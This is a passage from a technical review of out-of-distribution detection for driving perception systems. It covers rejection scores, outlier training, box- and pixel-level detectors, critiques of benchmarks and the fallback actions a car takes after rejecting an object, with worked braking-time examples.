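disagreement = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of H(each network's probabilities)

Suppose two networks both give a distant shape a 50% chance of being a car and a 50% chance of being a deer. The average of their predictions has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each prediction, so the disagreement is 0 even though the shape is ambiguous. If one network instead gives "car" a 99% chance and the other gives "deer" a 99% chance, the average is still an even split, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits.

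Five networks take about five times the computing of one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which it runs several times with some units randomly switched off on each run, but this still multiplies the computing a car must do in the fraction of a second it has to respond. Using several networks also fails whenever they make the same mistake, which is a real possibility if they all learned from the same data.

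### Training on outliers

A network can also learn from examples of things that it should not recognise. Dietterich, who advocates rejection, developed outlier exposure with Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika. Their method adds a large set of unrelated images to the training and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees them:

loss = E_known[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_outlier[−(1/K) · Σ log p_i(x)]

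The first term rewards correct classification of known objects. The second is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K, and λ sets its weight. After training, the highest softmax value is a better indicator of whether an object is known, because the network was trained to spread probability evenly across the classes when it is not.

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy. They choose one limit, m_in, that the energy of known images should stay below, and another, m_out, that the energy of outliers should stay above. The training penalty is

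[max(0, E_known − m_in)]² + [max(0, m_out − E_outlier)]².

If m_out is −5, an outlier with an energy of −3 adds nothing to the training loss, while one with an energy of −8 adds 3² = 9. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, excluding those that also occur in the CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-10, training with outliers reduced average FPR95 from 51% to 8.5% for the score used in outlier exposure, and from 33% to 3.3% for the energy score.

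These gains are very large and took only ten extra passes through the training data, but they depend on outliers that resemble the inputs the system will later receive. Such outliers are easier to obtain for small web photographs than for objects on a road.

Outliers also make it possible to add an "unknown" class. The softmax formula then has K + 1 terms, so some of the probability can go to that class. The extra class adds almost no computation when the system runs. It is hard to learn because it has to cover things as different as sofas, deer and cement mixers, while each of the other classes contains similar things, and the network can learn only from the examples it was given.

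### From whole images to boxes

Rejecting a whole image leaves a system with neither a class nor a location. That is acceptable for a food app, but a driving system needs a score for each object. An image of a road may contain six cars and a sofa, and rejecting the whole image because of the sofa would also discard the detected cars.

These rejection scores are fairly easy to apply to object detectors, because a detector computes raw scores and features for every box it proposes. Outlier examples are harder to obtain, because people would have to find and mark unknown objects in complicated scenes. Xuefeng Du and co-workers published two methods in 2022 that avoid this work.

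VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) generates artificial outliers as feature vectors, without creating images. Like the Mahalanobis method, it treats the feature vectors of each known class as a bell-shaped cluster. It then draws the outliers from the sparse edge of each cluster and trains the detector to give them a different energy from real objects.

*Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes STUD, a method that takes its outliers from driving video, where unlabelled billboards, traffic cones and street lights often appear. For each labelled object in a frame, STUD collects the boxes that the detector proposes in three nearby frames of the same video. It keeps only the middle fifth of these by energy, because boxes with low energy may hold known objects and boxes with high energy may be plain background. It then measures the squared distance s between the labelled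 object's features and those of each remaining box, and blends the boxes into one artificial unknown object, with weights proportional to exp(s). With three boxes at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the box least similar to the labelled object contributes most.

The detector learns to separate the known objects from the blends using the function 1 / [1 + exp(θE)], where E is the energy and θ is a learned weight. The result is near 1 for objects that look known and lower for the others. Training took about ten hours instead of the usual nine, and accuracy on known objects hardly changed.

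Du and colleagues trained the detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, and tested it on unknown objects from two other collections. On everyday photographs from MS-COCO, FPR95 was 52%, against 63% for the best earlier method in their comparison. On nuImages, whose driving scenes are closer to real use, it rose to 78%, only slightly better than the Mahalanobis score's 79%. Replacing the mined objects with known objects plus random noise lowered the AUROC on MS-COCO only from 0.86 to 0.84, so the mining itself added little.

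Du and colleagues also tried putting the mined objects into an added "unknown" class. FPR95 on MS-COCO rose to 84% and AUROC fell to 0.59, not far above guessing. They suggest that the extra class makes the classification task harder. This is only one experiment with one kind of outlier, but it is a reason for caution about the most obvious design.

### Reading the detector's inner layers

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) leaves the detector unchanged and adds a small network to monitor it. The method uses four of the detector's inner layers, chosen because each has a residual connection and batch normalisation. The residual connection carries a layer's input past the layer, which helps to preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation rescales values using averages from the training data. Those averages are wrong for unfamiliar inputs, so the rescaled values can be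 abnormally large.

For every box, SAFE cuts the matching region out of the four layers, condenses it into one vector and passes that to the small network, which returns a strangeness score between 0 and 1. The small network trains on known objects only. Half its examples are ordinary images, and the others are the same images after a change designed to disturb the detector:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

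∇J is the direction in which changing the pixels raises the detector's error, and ε sets the size of the change. The small network learns to tell the original inputs from the changed ones, on the assumption that a real unknown object will disturb the same layers.

Wilson and colleagues compared the methods on a detector trained on BDD100K, taking the unknown objects from two collections of general photographs. The table gives FPR95, for which lower is better.

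| Method | Retrains the detector? | OpenImages | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | No | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Energy | No | 55.0% | 60.1% |
| ViM | No | 53.8% | 54.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | No | 44.5% | 47.3% |
| VOS | Yes | 35.5% | 44.3% |
| SAFE | No | 16.0% | 32.6% |

SAFE was clearly the best here, and its figures fell to 14% and 22% with a different detector design. It still accepted some objects that resemble known ones, such as an aeroplane the detector had labelled as a truck and a car. The ranking of the other methods depends on the training data. With a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the Mahalanobis score accepted 96% of the unknown objects from both collections, which makes it useless in that setting.

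Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the datasets have the same names. The energy score has an FPR95 of 60% on MS-COCO in this table but 78% in Du and colleagues' tests. Neither group counts it as a failure when the detector ignores an unknown object.

When STUD or SAFE rejects an object, the system still has a box labeled "unknown", and the planner can use the box's position and size. However, FPR95 and AUROC measure only how well a method assigns that label, so a detector could score well on both while drawing boxes that fit unknown objects badly.

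### Laser scans

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) adapted several of these scores to a detector that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in laser scans. The detector had labelled a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86. It computes its features on a grid seen from above, so for each box they took the feature vector at the grid position that produced the box.

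Datasets of laser scans label only a few classes, and sensors differ too much for their scans to be mixed freely. To create test data, Huang and colleagues therefore pasted unknown objects into existing scans from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. Some objects came from a simulator, and others were real, including plant pots, road signs, motorcycles and diggers. The team kept each object at its original distance so that the density of laser points stayed realistic, and used only objects that the detector mistook for a known class with a score above 0.3.

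Two methods did best overall, with an AUROC of 0.90 each. One was the highest softmax value. The other was a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from feature vectors h to simple bell-shaped variables u. Because the transformation is reversible, the method can compute how densely the training data fill the space around any h:

log p(h) = log q(u) + log|det(∂u/∂h)|

Here q is the bell-shaped density, and the last term corrects for stretching by the flow. A low density means the object is unusual. The flow must be trained separately, but this training doesn't require examples of unknown objects.

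No method did best on every kind of object. The softmax score reached 0.96 on simulated objects but 0.83 on the pots, racks and signs, where the flow reached 0.92. For unusual vehicles, the Mahalanobis distance was best at 0.88. Disagreement, measured with Monte Carlo dropout, scored 0.60 overall and 0.45 on the simulated objects, which is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues conclude that a system may need several scores at once.

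The designer decides what the system does with a rejected box. If the system deletes it, the car no longer brakes hard for a bike rack on the pavement, the kind of error that motivated the work. But if the deleted box surrounded a sofa in the lane, the planner will treat the road as clear. Keeping the box and changing its label to "unknown" avoids this, although the planner then has more boxes to process.

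### Pixels on the road

A segmentation network assigns every pixel a class, such as road, car or sky. It can therefore give an unfamiliar object an anomaly score even where a detector would not draw a box.

*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies the nearest-neighbour method in this way. The network's encoder divides the image into a grid and computes a feature vector for each position. The method compares each of these with a library of N reference vectors from the training images and takes the average distance to the k closest:

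s_j = (1/k) · (d_j(1) + … + d_j(k))

The method is hard to scale to large libraries because it compares every position in the image grid with every library vector. A grid of 64 by 128 positions and a library of 10,000 vectors would require about 82 million distances per image.

Pixel-level rejection marks a patch of the image as "unknown". The patch shows the object's outline and leaves the labels of the surrounding road intact, but it has no bounding box or distance. Another component has to group the marked pixels into objects, and a laser scanner or a second camera has to supply the planner with each object's distance, such as 30 m for a sofa.

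### Methods in 2025 and 2026

The benchmark scores above date from 2016 to 2023, but the formulas behind them remain relevant. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called the highest softmax value a baseline that was not trivial to beat. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues still describe it as highly competitive, even on more sophisticated benchmarks, although they argue that such scores cannot reliably show whether an input is new. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* uses Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance from 2022. The low-confidence screening in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) is close to the 2016 baseline.

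Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat rejection as part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The argument holds only for the conditions that the designers specified, so a runtime monitor has to detect when the system has left them. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside those conditions, but the car is supposed to recognise a rare European sign even if it was trained on few images of it. A strangeness score may flag both signs, but the developers need to add training data for the European one.

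## What rejection methods miss

Most strangeness scores depend on what a network learned while separating the known classes. Li and colleagues argue that this is the wrong source of information for finding unknown objects. The scores measure distance from the training features or doubt about which known class to choose, and neither is the same as the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Both often rise and fall with that probability, so the scores do reasonably well on some benchmarks, but in some common situations they do not.

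### Features the network never needed

Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of its test images correctly. When they then gave it photographs of dogs, the feature vectors fell almost entirely among those of the cats. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

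Three classes is a short list, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled feature vectors of both known and unknown images. No deployed system has labelled examples of the unknown objects it will meet, so the oracle should come close to the best result that any feature-based score could reach. It still could not clearly separate known from unknown images on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 irreducible, which is a little strong because a linear classifier draws a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. But a practical score would have to find the curved boundary without any unknown examples.

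The Mahalanobis distance also performed well below the oracle. It uses every direction in feature space, including many that carry no information about whether an object is known. When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to select a smaller set of directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions selected for one collection of unknown images made the score worse on others. A team that tunes a car's rejection score on sofas and mattresses could make it worse at flagging fallen branches.

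### Confident when wrong, unsure when right

Scores based on the output have the same weakness, since the network computes its output from its features. Li and colleagues trained a small network only on cars and trucks. It labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate dogs from trucks.

Rejection methods can also make the opposite error and reject familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the known classes, so a network's uncertainty about which one to name is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from outside the thousand known classes, the AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 0.6. A distant vehicle that could be a car or a van would cause the same problem on a road.

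Across 14 networks and three collections of unknown images, a threshold on the highest softmax value that accepted 95% of known images also let through an average of 66.5% of unknown ones (the FPR95). The average FPR95 was also above 60% for the highest raw score, the energy and the entropy of the output.

### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, offer an explanation of why such scores work as often as they do. They propose that the scores mainly detect the absence of familiar features, and hardly respond to the presence of new ones. The raw score for class k is a weighted sum of the features h:

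z_k = Σ_j w_kj · h_j

Suppose the class "car" gives a weight of 2 to each of three features: wheels, a windscreen and a number plate. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the network rejects any object that scores below 3. A car in full view scores 6. A sofa scores 0, so the network rejects it. The sofa's cushions don't affect the score because the network has no feature for cushions. A trailer with wheels and a number plate scores 4, so the network accepts it as a car, but it rejects a real car that scores 2 because a lorry hides everything except the wheels.

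Dietterich and Guyer tested the idea with a network trained on eight everyday classes, including dogs and trains. They held out seven others, including sofas and cars. They blurred the main object in images of the known classes to find which features depended on it. They then examined the held-out image with the lowest top score. About 83% of its shortfall, 6.2 of 7.5 points, came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise its score, but responded weakly to this image.

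The hypothesis also predicted that if detection depends on whether the features of a particular class are missing, the highest raw score should work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a feature the same weight for every class. It did on all five test sets, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.60 on CIFAR-10. In the tests on a driving detector, by contrast, the Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax score. One possible reason is that Dietterich's CIFAR-10 test took the known and unknown classes from the same collection, so a difference in photographic style could not help tell them apart.

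A known object should look unfamiliar when part of it is hidden. When the known objects were blurred, an extreme form of hiding, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. A rejection method may therefore mistake a car half hidden by other traffic for an unknown object.

Unknown objects are more dangerous when they share many features with a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency to confuse such objects with known ones at high confidence. *COSTARR* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. A classifier's weights shrink the features that do not help identify a given class, but those features may still show that the object is something else. COSTARR therefore uses the features from both before and after weighting.

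### More data, larger networks and extra classes

Training on more varied images improves the detection of unknown objects, as would be expected if missing features are the problem. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes from CIFAR-100 and another on the same ten plus 80 more, then scored only the original ten. The additional classes raised the AUROC for unknown objects from 0.76 to 0.89. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting unknown images.

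Larger networks have not removed the problem. The largest in Li's scaling test was a version of DINOv2, which learns features from an internet-scale collection of images without class labels. With its features, the oracle still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score did worse. Some of the gains from larger training sets are also hard to interpret, because several of the best networks had trained on a larger version of ImageNet that contained the supposedly unknown classes. Such training could help a carmaker with sofas, but the gains are weak evidence of how well networks handle objects that the larger collection also lacks.

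Adding an "unknown" class helps a network flag only objects that resemble the class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Disagreement between networks becomes a less reliable sign of unknown objects as the training data for the known classes grow. The plausible networks become more alike and disagree less, although the world contains as many unknown objects as before. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a simple model of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting unknown images as they gave it more training data.

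Estimating how common an input is among the known data, as the normalising flow did for laser scans, is not enough to determine how likely it is to be unknown. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio p(x | unknown) / p(x), and a model of the known data supplies only p(x). Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for known objects and on 2 for unknown ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known objects assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero assigns lower likelihoods to larger values, which happens to be the right order here, and reaches 0.92. The wrong model detects unknown objects better in this example, but choosing it deliberately would require knowing where the unknown objects lie.

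### Detecting a change or coping with it

Outlier exposure greatly improved detection in earlier tests, but Li and colleagues found that it also made classification less accurate. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers, three times each. The outliers improved detection on most collections of unknown classes, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, which they tested with photographs of the same classes from other collections and with CIFAR-10 images that had 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, snow and motion blur. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell.

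They attribute the loss to the training, which makes the network uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs. A car in fog differs from the clear training images, so the network may spread its probability over the classes, as it learned to do for outliers. Where fog is common and unknown objects such as sofas are rare on the road, the lost accuracy on cars would outweigh the better rejection. The experiment used one small network and tiny images, though, so the loss in a driving system could be quite different.

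Li and colleagues advise designers to decide whether they want a warning or a correct answer when inputs shift. They think many users would prefer a correct answer for mild covariate shifts, such as noisy images or scans from another hospital. They also point out that engineers design networks to give the same output when only the appearance of a class changes. If a network succeeds, its output contains no sign of changes such as fog.

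This makes it hard for one output to be unaffected by fog and also indicate it. A system can still recognise cars in fog and flag sofas, because fog is a covariate shift and a sofa is a semantic shift. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) introduces a test that requires both abilities. It penalises a detector for rejecting mildly or moderately damaged images of known objects, and for accepting images that contain no known object. At the most severe level of damage, the detector may reject images without penalty. The general-purpose detector whose scores the paper plots became more uncertain as the damage increased, and less accurate as its uncertainty rose. A threshold on uncertainty can therefore keep many of the mildly damaged images and reject many of those too damaged to use.

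Training on additional labelled classes may also be less harmful than outlier exposure, since it teaches the network to recognize more classes rather than to be less confident. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment measured only detection, so it doesn't show how well such a network performs in fog.

### Wrong answers on familiar inputs

A planner needs protection from wrong outputs, whether or not the input was unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should therefore judge a runtime monitor by the errors it catches. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

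D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts every input the model answers correctly and rejects all others. The inputs it should reject therefore depend on the model, and retraining can change them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead aims to reject inputs that differ from the training data, so it can reject inputs the model gets right and accept inputs it gets wrong.

| Input | Network's answer | Example | Perfect OOD detector | Perfect error monitor |
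|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | A car in daylight, labelled "car" | Accepts | Accepts |
| Familiar | Wrong | A pedestrian in daylight, labelled "cyclist" | Accepts | Rejects |
| Unfamiliar | Right | A badly overexposed cat, labelled "cat" | Rejects | Accepts |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A sofa, labelled "car" | Rejects | Rejects |

The cat comes from Guérin's tests. The strongest of three brightness changes cut the network's accuracy from 94% to 38%, but the network still named that cat correctly. It is also unclear when brightened images become OOD. The network was still right 80% of the time at the mildest change, and any cutoff a researcher chooses is a matter of judgement. It is much easier to check whether the network named an image correctly.

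Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by giving it the true labels. They tested it with two network designs and three collections of known images, pairing each collection with nine kinds of unfamiliar data. When the unfamiliar data were new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. It missed a larger share under covariate shifts and deliberate attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

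The share of errors that rejection methods miss depends on how common unknown objects are. Suppose a network names 94% of known objects correctly. With 10,000 known and 10,000 unknown objects, it makes 600 errors on the known objects and 10,000 on the unknown ones, so a perfect detector of unknown objects catches 94% of all errors. With 10,000 known objects and only 100 unknown ones, the same detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. Some of the 600 errors it misses may be harmless, such as labelling a van as a truck, but labelling a pedestrian as a signpost is dangerous.

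The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and got different rankings for catching errors and for catching OOD inputs. They also used their definition to improve one of the monitors slightly. A monitor usually learns what is normal from all the training data, including images that the network misclassifies, which for their CIFAR-10 network were 127 of 50,000. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no additional false alarms.

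Later work uses the same distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to vision-based landing.

A system cannot name an unknown object correctly, because no name on its list is right, but it can still measure the object correctly. For example, it may label a sofa "car" but correctly place it 30 m away. A monitor that rejects the whole output because of the name will also discard the correct distance. An error monitor for driving should therefore check the name and the measurements separately.

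### Objects without a box

Dietterich and Guyer warn that a familiar object can hide a new one in the same image, because the familiar one supplies all the expected features. They suggest detecting the objects first and then scoring each one separately, but this does not help when the detector misses an object.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the usual benchmark for this task, which was used to compare SAFE with other methods, conceals such failures. Its MS-COCO and OpenImages photographs are supposed to contain none of the detector's classes, so every box the detector draws on them counts as an error. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates these boxes from those on ordinary test images.

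A standard detector trained on BDD100K produced no box above the confidence threshold in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the MS-COCO photographs. When trained on PASCAL-VOC, it produced none in 27% and 36%, respectively. The evaluation excludes photographs without a box, so a method's score does not drop when it misses an unknown object completely.

Counting the objects that the detector misses can change a headline figure a lot. Suppose 100 OpenImages photographs contain one unknown object each, and the detector draws a box around the object in 41 of them. At SAFE's FPR95 of 16%, the system flags 34 of those objects as unknown and misnames about 7 as known objects. It ignores the other 59. These are general photographs, not road scenes, so the share of ignored objects on a real road could be much lower.

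Montoya and colleagues show a picture of camels for which the measures count a mistaken "car" prediction but not whether the detector missed the camels. The photographs also contain known classes, though they are not supposed to. Many show people, who are sometimes unlabelled, and many show dining tables on which only the cutlery and food are labelled. If a detector correctly finds a person in such a photograph, the detection is marked as wrong, and so is a score that rates it as reliable.

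Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, first using their labels and then by inspecting the rest by hand. They sorted the unknown objects by how closely they resembled the known classes and added measures that use the true position of every labelled unknown object. One is the share of these objects that the system finds and reports as unknown, and another is the share that it reports as a known class. Unknown objects that resemble known ones, such as a fox when "dog" is a known class, were easier to locate than very different objects but were more often mistaken for a known class. The unknown objects that are easiest to reject with a score attached to boxes are therefore the ones that the detector is most likely to miss.

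Oksuz and colleagues doubt that researchers can define an unknown object at the level of boxes. Unless someone has labelled every pixel of the training images, an unlabelled sofa in them counts as both an unknown object and background. They also criticise earlier test sets for having only 1,000 to 2,000 unknown images, and built one with 110,000. They instead accept or reject the whole image. To decide, they take the three most confident detections in the image, subtract each confidence from 1 and average the results.

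This simple score had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 for general-purpose detectors and 0.97 to 0.98 for driving detectors. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that object detectors are naturally good at this because they train on perhaps a thousand times as many background regions as regions containing objects, and so learn not to be confident everywhere. But for the general-purpose detectors, AUROC fell to between 0.84 and 0.86 on the unknown images most like the known ones.

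A scene with both known and unknown objects is a harder test for a whole-image score. If a road image contains a sofa, which is unknown to the detector, and three cars that it finds with confidences of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the image's uncertainty is only 0.03 and the system accepts it. The 110,000 unknown images include no such scene, because none contains an object from a known class.

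## What the system does after it rejects an input

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even when it has reason to distrust one of its networks. Doing nothing is also an action, because a car at 15 m/s travels another 7.5 m in the half second after its monitor rejects an object. Rejection therefore passes the decision to a fallback, which is whatever the system does when it has no normal output it can trust. The harm done by the fallback is the rejection cost d in Chow's rule, so designers need to know the fallback before they can set a sensible threshold.

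Research has concentrated on deciding when to reject an input, and most of the studies that Ferreira and colleagues surveyed stop once the monitor raises a flag. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, treat the fallback as a separate design step that follows the choice of detector and threshold. The fallback can be as simple as taking no action in some applications, while others need a sophisticated control policy. Hodge and colleagues expect developers to decide how to respond to monitor alerts as part of deployment, including what to do immediately and how to correct the fault later.

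### How long the car has to decide

Suppose the car at 15 m/s needs 0.5 s between a decision to stop and the full effect of its brakes, and then slows at 6 m/s². It travels 7.5 m during the delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, or 26.25 m in total. With the unknown object 30 m ahead, 3.75 m remain. The car covers that distance in 0.25 s, which is all the time it has to detect the object, score it and choose a response. In general, the time available is

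t = D/v − τ − v/(2a),

where D is the distance to the object, v the speed, τ the delay and a the deceleration.

If the decision takes 0.5 s instead of 0.25 s, the car hits the object at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). A lower starting speed gives the car more time to decide. It has 1 s at 12 m/s and about 1.7 s at 10 m/s, compared with 0.25 s at 15 m/s. This is a reason to slow down where the system's perception is likely to be poor, before it has rejected anything. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that drones could avoid aggressive manoeuvres in regions where they have little data.

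### What each fallback needs

Slowing down is the least demanding response. The car needs some room behind it, but it does not have to identify the object or find a place to stop. Slowing only postpones the decision, though the extra time may allow the system to make a better one.

Stopping is a suitable response only where standing still is safe. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile factory robot that can compare its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. It can stop for every obstacle because it does little harm when stationary. They warn that emergency braking may be unsafe for a car on a motorway. A delivery drone has a similar problem because it stops by landing, and Sinha and colleagues note that it must not land on a busy road while its sensing is limited. Their household robot arm has a much easier fallback, since it can leave an unfamiliar object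 alone rather than risk dropping and damaging it.

After rejecting an input, the system can use another sensor, which helps if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare the outlines in a labelled image with laser points, or compare detections from two cameras to find objects that one of them missed. These checks work for geometry, but a simple sensor signal cannot confirm that an object is a sofa. A car can still brake for the object without identifying it. Software that removes fog or noise from the image can also help when fog or noise caused the error, but not when the image is clear and the network has no class for the object.

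A person needs time to understand the scene, and 0.25 s is too short for anyone. Ferreira and colleagues call a handover to the driver hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction. A remote operator also needs a working connection. Remote help is therefore more useful for a car that has already stopped and cannot work out how to continue.

The system can also try to get a better view. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that choose actions partly for what those actions will let them see. A car might move within its lane to look past a lorry, or approach slowly. An object looks 1.5 times as tall from 20 m as from 30 m. But Li, Guo and colleagues warn that a promising viewpoint may be unreachable, unsafe or uninformative, or require too many resources. At 15 m/s, the car gets from 30 m to 20 m in 0.67 s, but is then too close to stop in time. At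 10 m/s, the same approach takes 1 s and leaves about 0.7 s to decide.

Some designers prefer to switch to a separate, simpler controller when the monitor flags an input. Haider and colleagues cite one such proposal, whose developers claim that only the recovery system, not the learned components, would then need certification. Ferreira and colleagues say this is difficult for vision, because a simple controller is hard to build without relying on machine learning to know where things are. This objection is strong for cars, because even pulling over requires finding the edge of the road and the traffic beside it.

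### False alarms and smoothing

Even a slightly harmful fallback becomes a serious problem if the monitor triggers it constantly. Suppose a car has ten known objects in view, processes ten frames a second and uses a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects. It scores known objects 100 times a second and wrongly flags about five of those detections, so it could hardly drive if it braked for every flag.

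The usual remedy is to smooth the flags over time, for example by acting only when the same object is flagged in several successive frames. If the errors in different frames were independent, the chance of k false flags in a row would be 0.05^k, with these results:

| Successive flags required | False alarms from ten known objects | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 a second | none |
| 2 | 1 every 4 seconds | 0.1 s |
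| 3 | 1 every 80 seconds | 0.2 s |
| 4 | 1 every 27 minutes | 0.3 s |

At 15 m/s, waiting for a third flag uses 0.2 s of the 0.25 s available, and waiting for a fourth takes too long. Smoothing also makes it easier to miss a real unknown object. If the score flags a sofa in 80% of frames, it has only a 51% chance of flagging it in all of the first three.

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. A car half hidden by a lorry can look strange for many frames in a row. Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot's successive inputs are correlated, and that designers need a way to tell lasting errors from sporadic ones. In the extreme case, the 5% error rate arises because the system flags one car in twenty in every frame and never flags the others. Smoothing would then remove no false alarms, and about 40% of scenes with ten cars would contain at least one.

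Braking for a false alarm can cause a crash. Suppose a second car follows 15 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react. If the first car brakes at 6 m/s² and the second then brakes equally hard, they collide at a relative speed of about 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the first car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by only about 2 m before the driver behind reacts.

The planner can ignore flagged objects that are outside its path. If one of the ten known objects is in the path and the system waits for three flags, independent errors would still cause a false alarm about every 13 minutes. That is far too often if the system makes a hard stop each time, but it might be acceptable if the system only slows slightly.

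### SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency and published the full argument for its safety. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. When its radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than 4 s, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. Rules then exclude impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes at full force only if the detection passes every check.

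The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (here at most 1,024) and then rebuilds the image from them. It learns to do this accurately for images like those in its training set. The strangeness score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and SMIRK rejects the image if the score exceeds 0.004.

In SMIRK, a rejection prevents braking. Dietterich proposes the opposite, that the car should slow down for an unfamiliar object. The difference comes from the hazard analysis by Borg and colleagues. Hitting a missed pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake to avoid it. Needless emergency braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Borg and colleagues also assume that the car has other systems for hazards such as large animals. The design is therefore reasonable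 for a car with an attentive driver. A driverless car that used the same rule for all obstacles would not brake for a sofa that it had correctly recognised as unfamiliar, and would hit it.

The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, which served as the unknown objects. They required the system to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and produce at most one false detection per thousand images. The autoencoder was so unreliable on close-up images that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

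SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a rejected object stays rejected. This keeps SMIRK from rejecting a cone in one frame and accepting it in a later one as the car approaches, but it also makes a single wrong rejection permanent. At 15 m/s, the car first examines a pedestrian from 60 m away. If SMIRK wrongly rejects that first image, the about 33 frames it records before the car is 10 m away cannot correct the mistake. Borg and colleagues could adopt the rule because each of their scenarios contains only one object.

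### A parking monitor and a test on real images

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a monitor, FuzzOD, that stops a simulated driverless car for unfamiliar objects. The car is controlled by a parking system developed at the car-parts maker DENSO. FuzzOD uses a separate network to estimate depth and motion from the camera images, and compares these estimates with the object detector's output. The less they agree, the higher the risk it assigns.

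When the developers placed animals in the simulated car park, the detector usually failed to recognise them because its training data contained none. FuzzOD raised the risk level and signalled another component, which stopped the car. This kind of monitor does not need the detector to draw a box, so it can catch objects that never receive a box-based score. The car park test was only a demonstration, with no reported rate of missed animals or needless stops.

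Needless stops matter less in a car park. The car's top speed is 2.8 m/s, so with a 0.5 s delay and braking at 7 m/s² it stops in about 2 m. Esen and Liao treat being stationary as a safe state, which is much more plausible in a car park than on a motorway.

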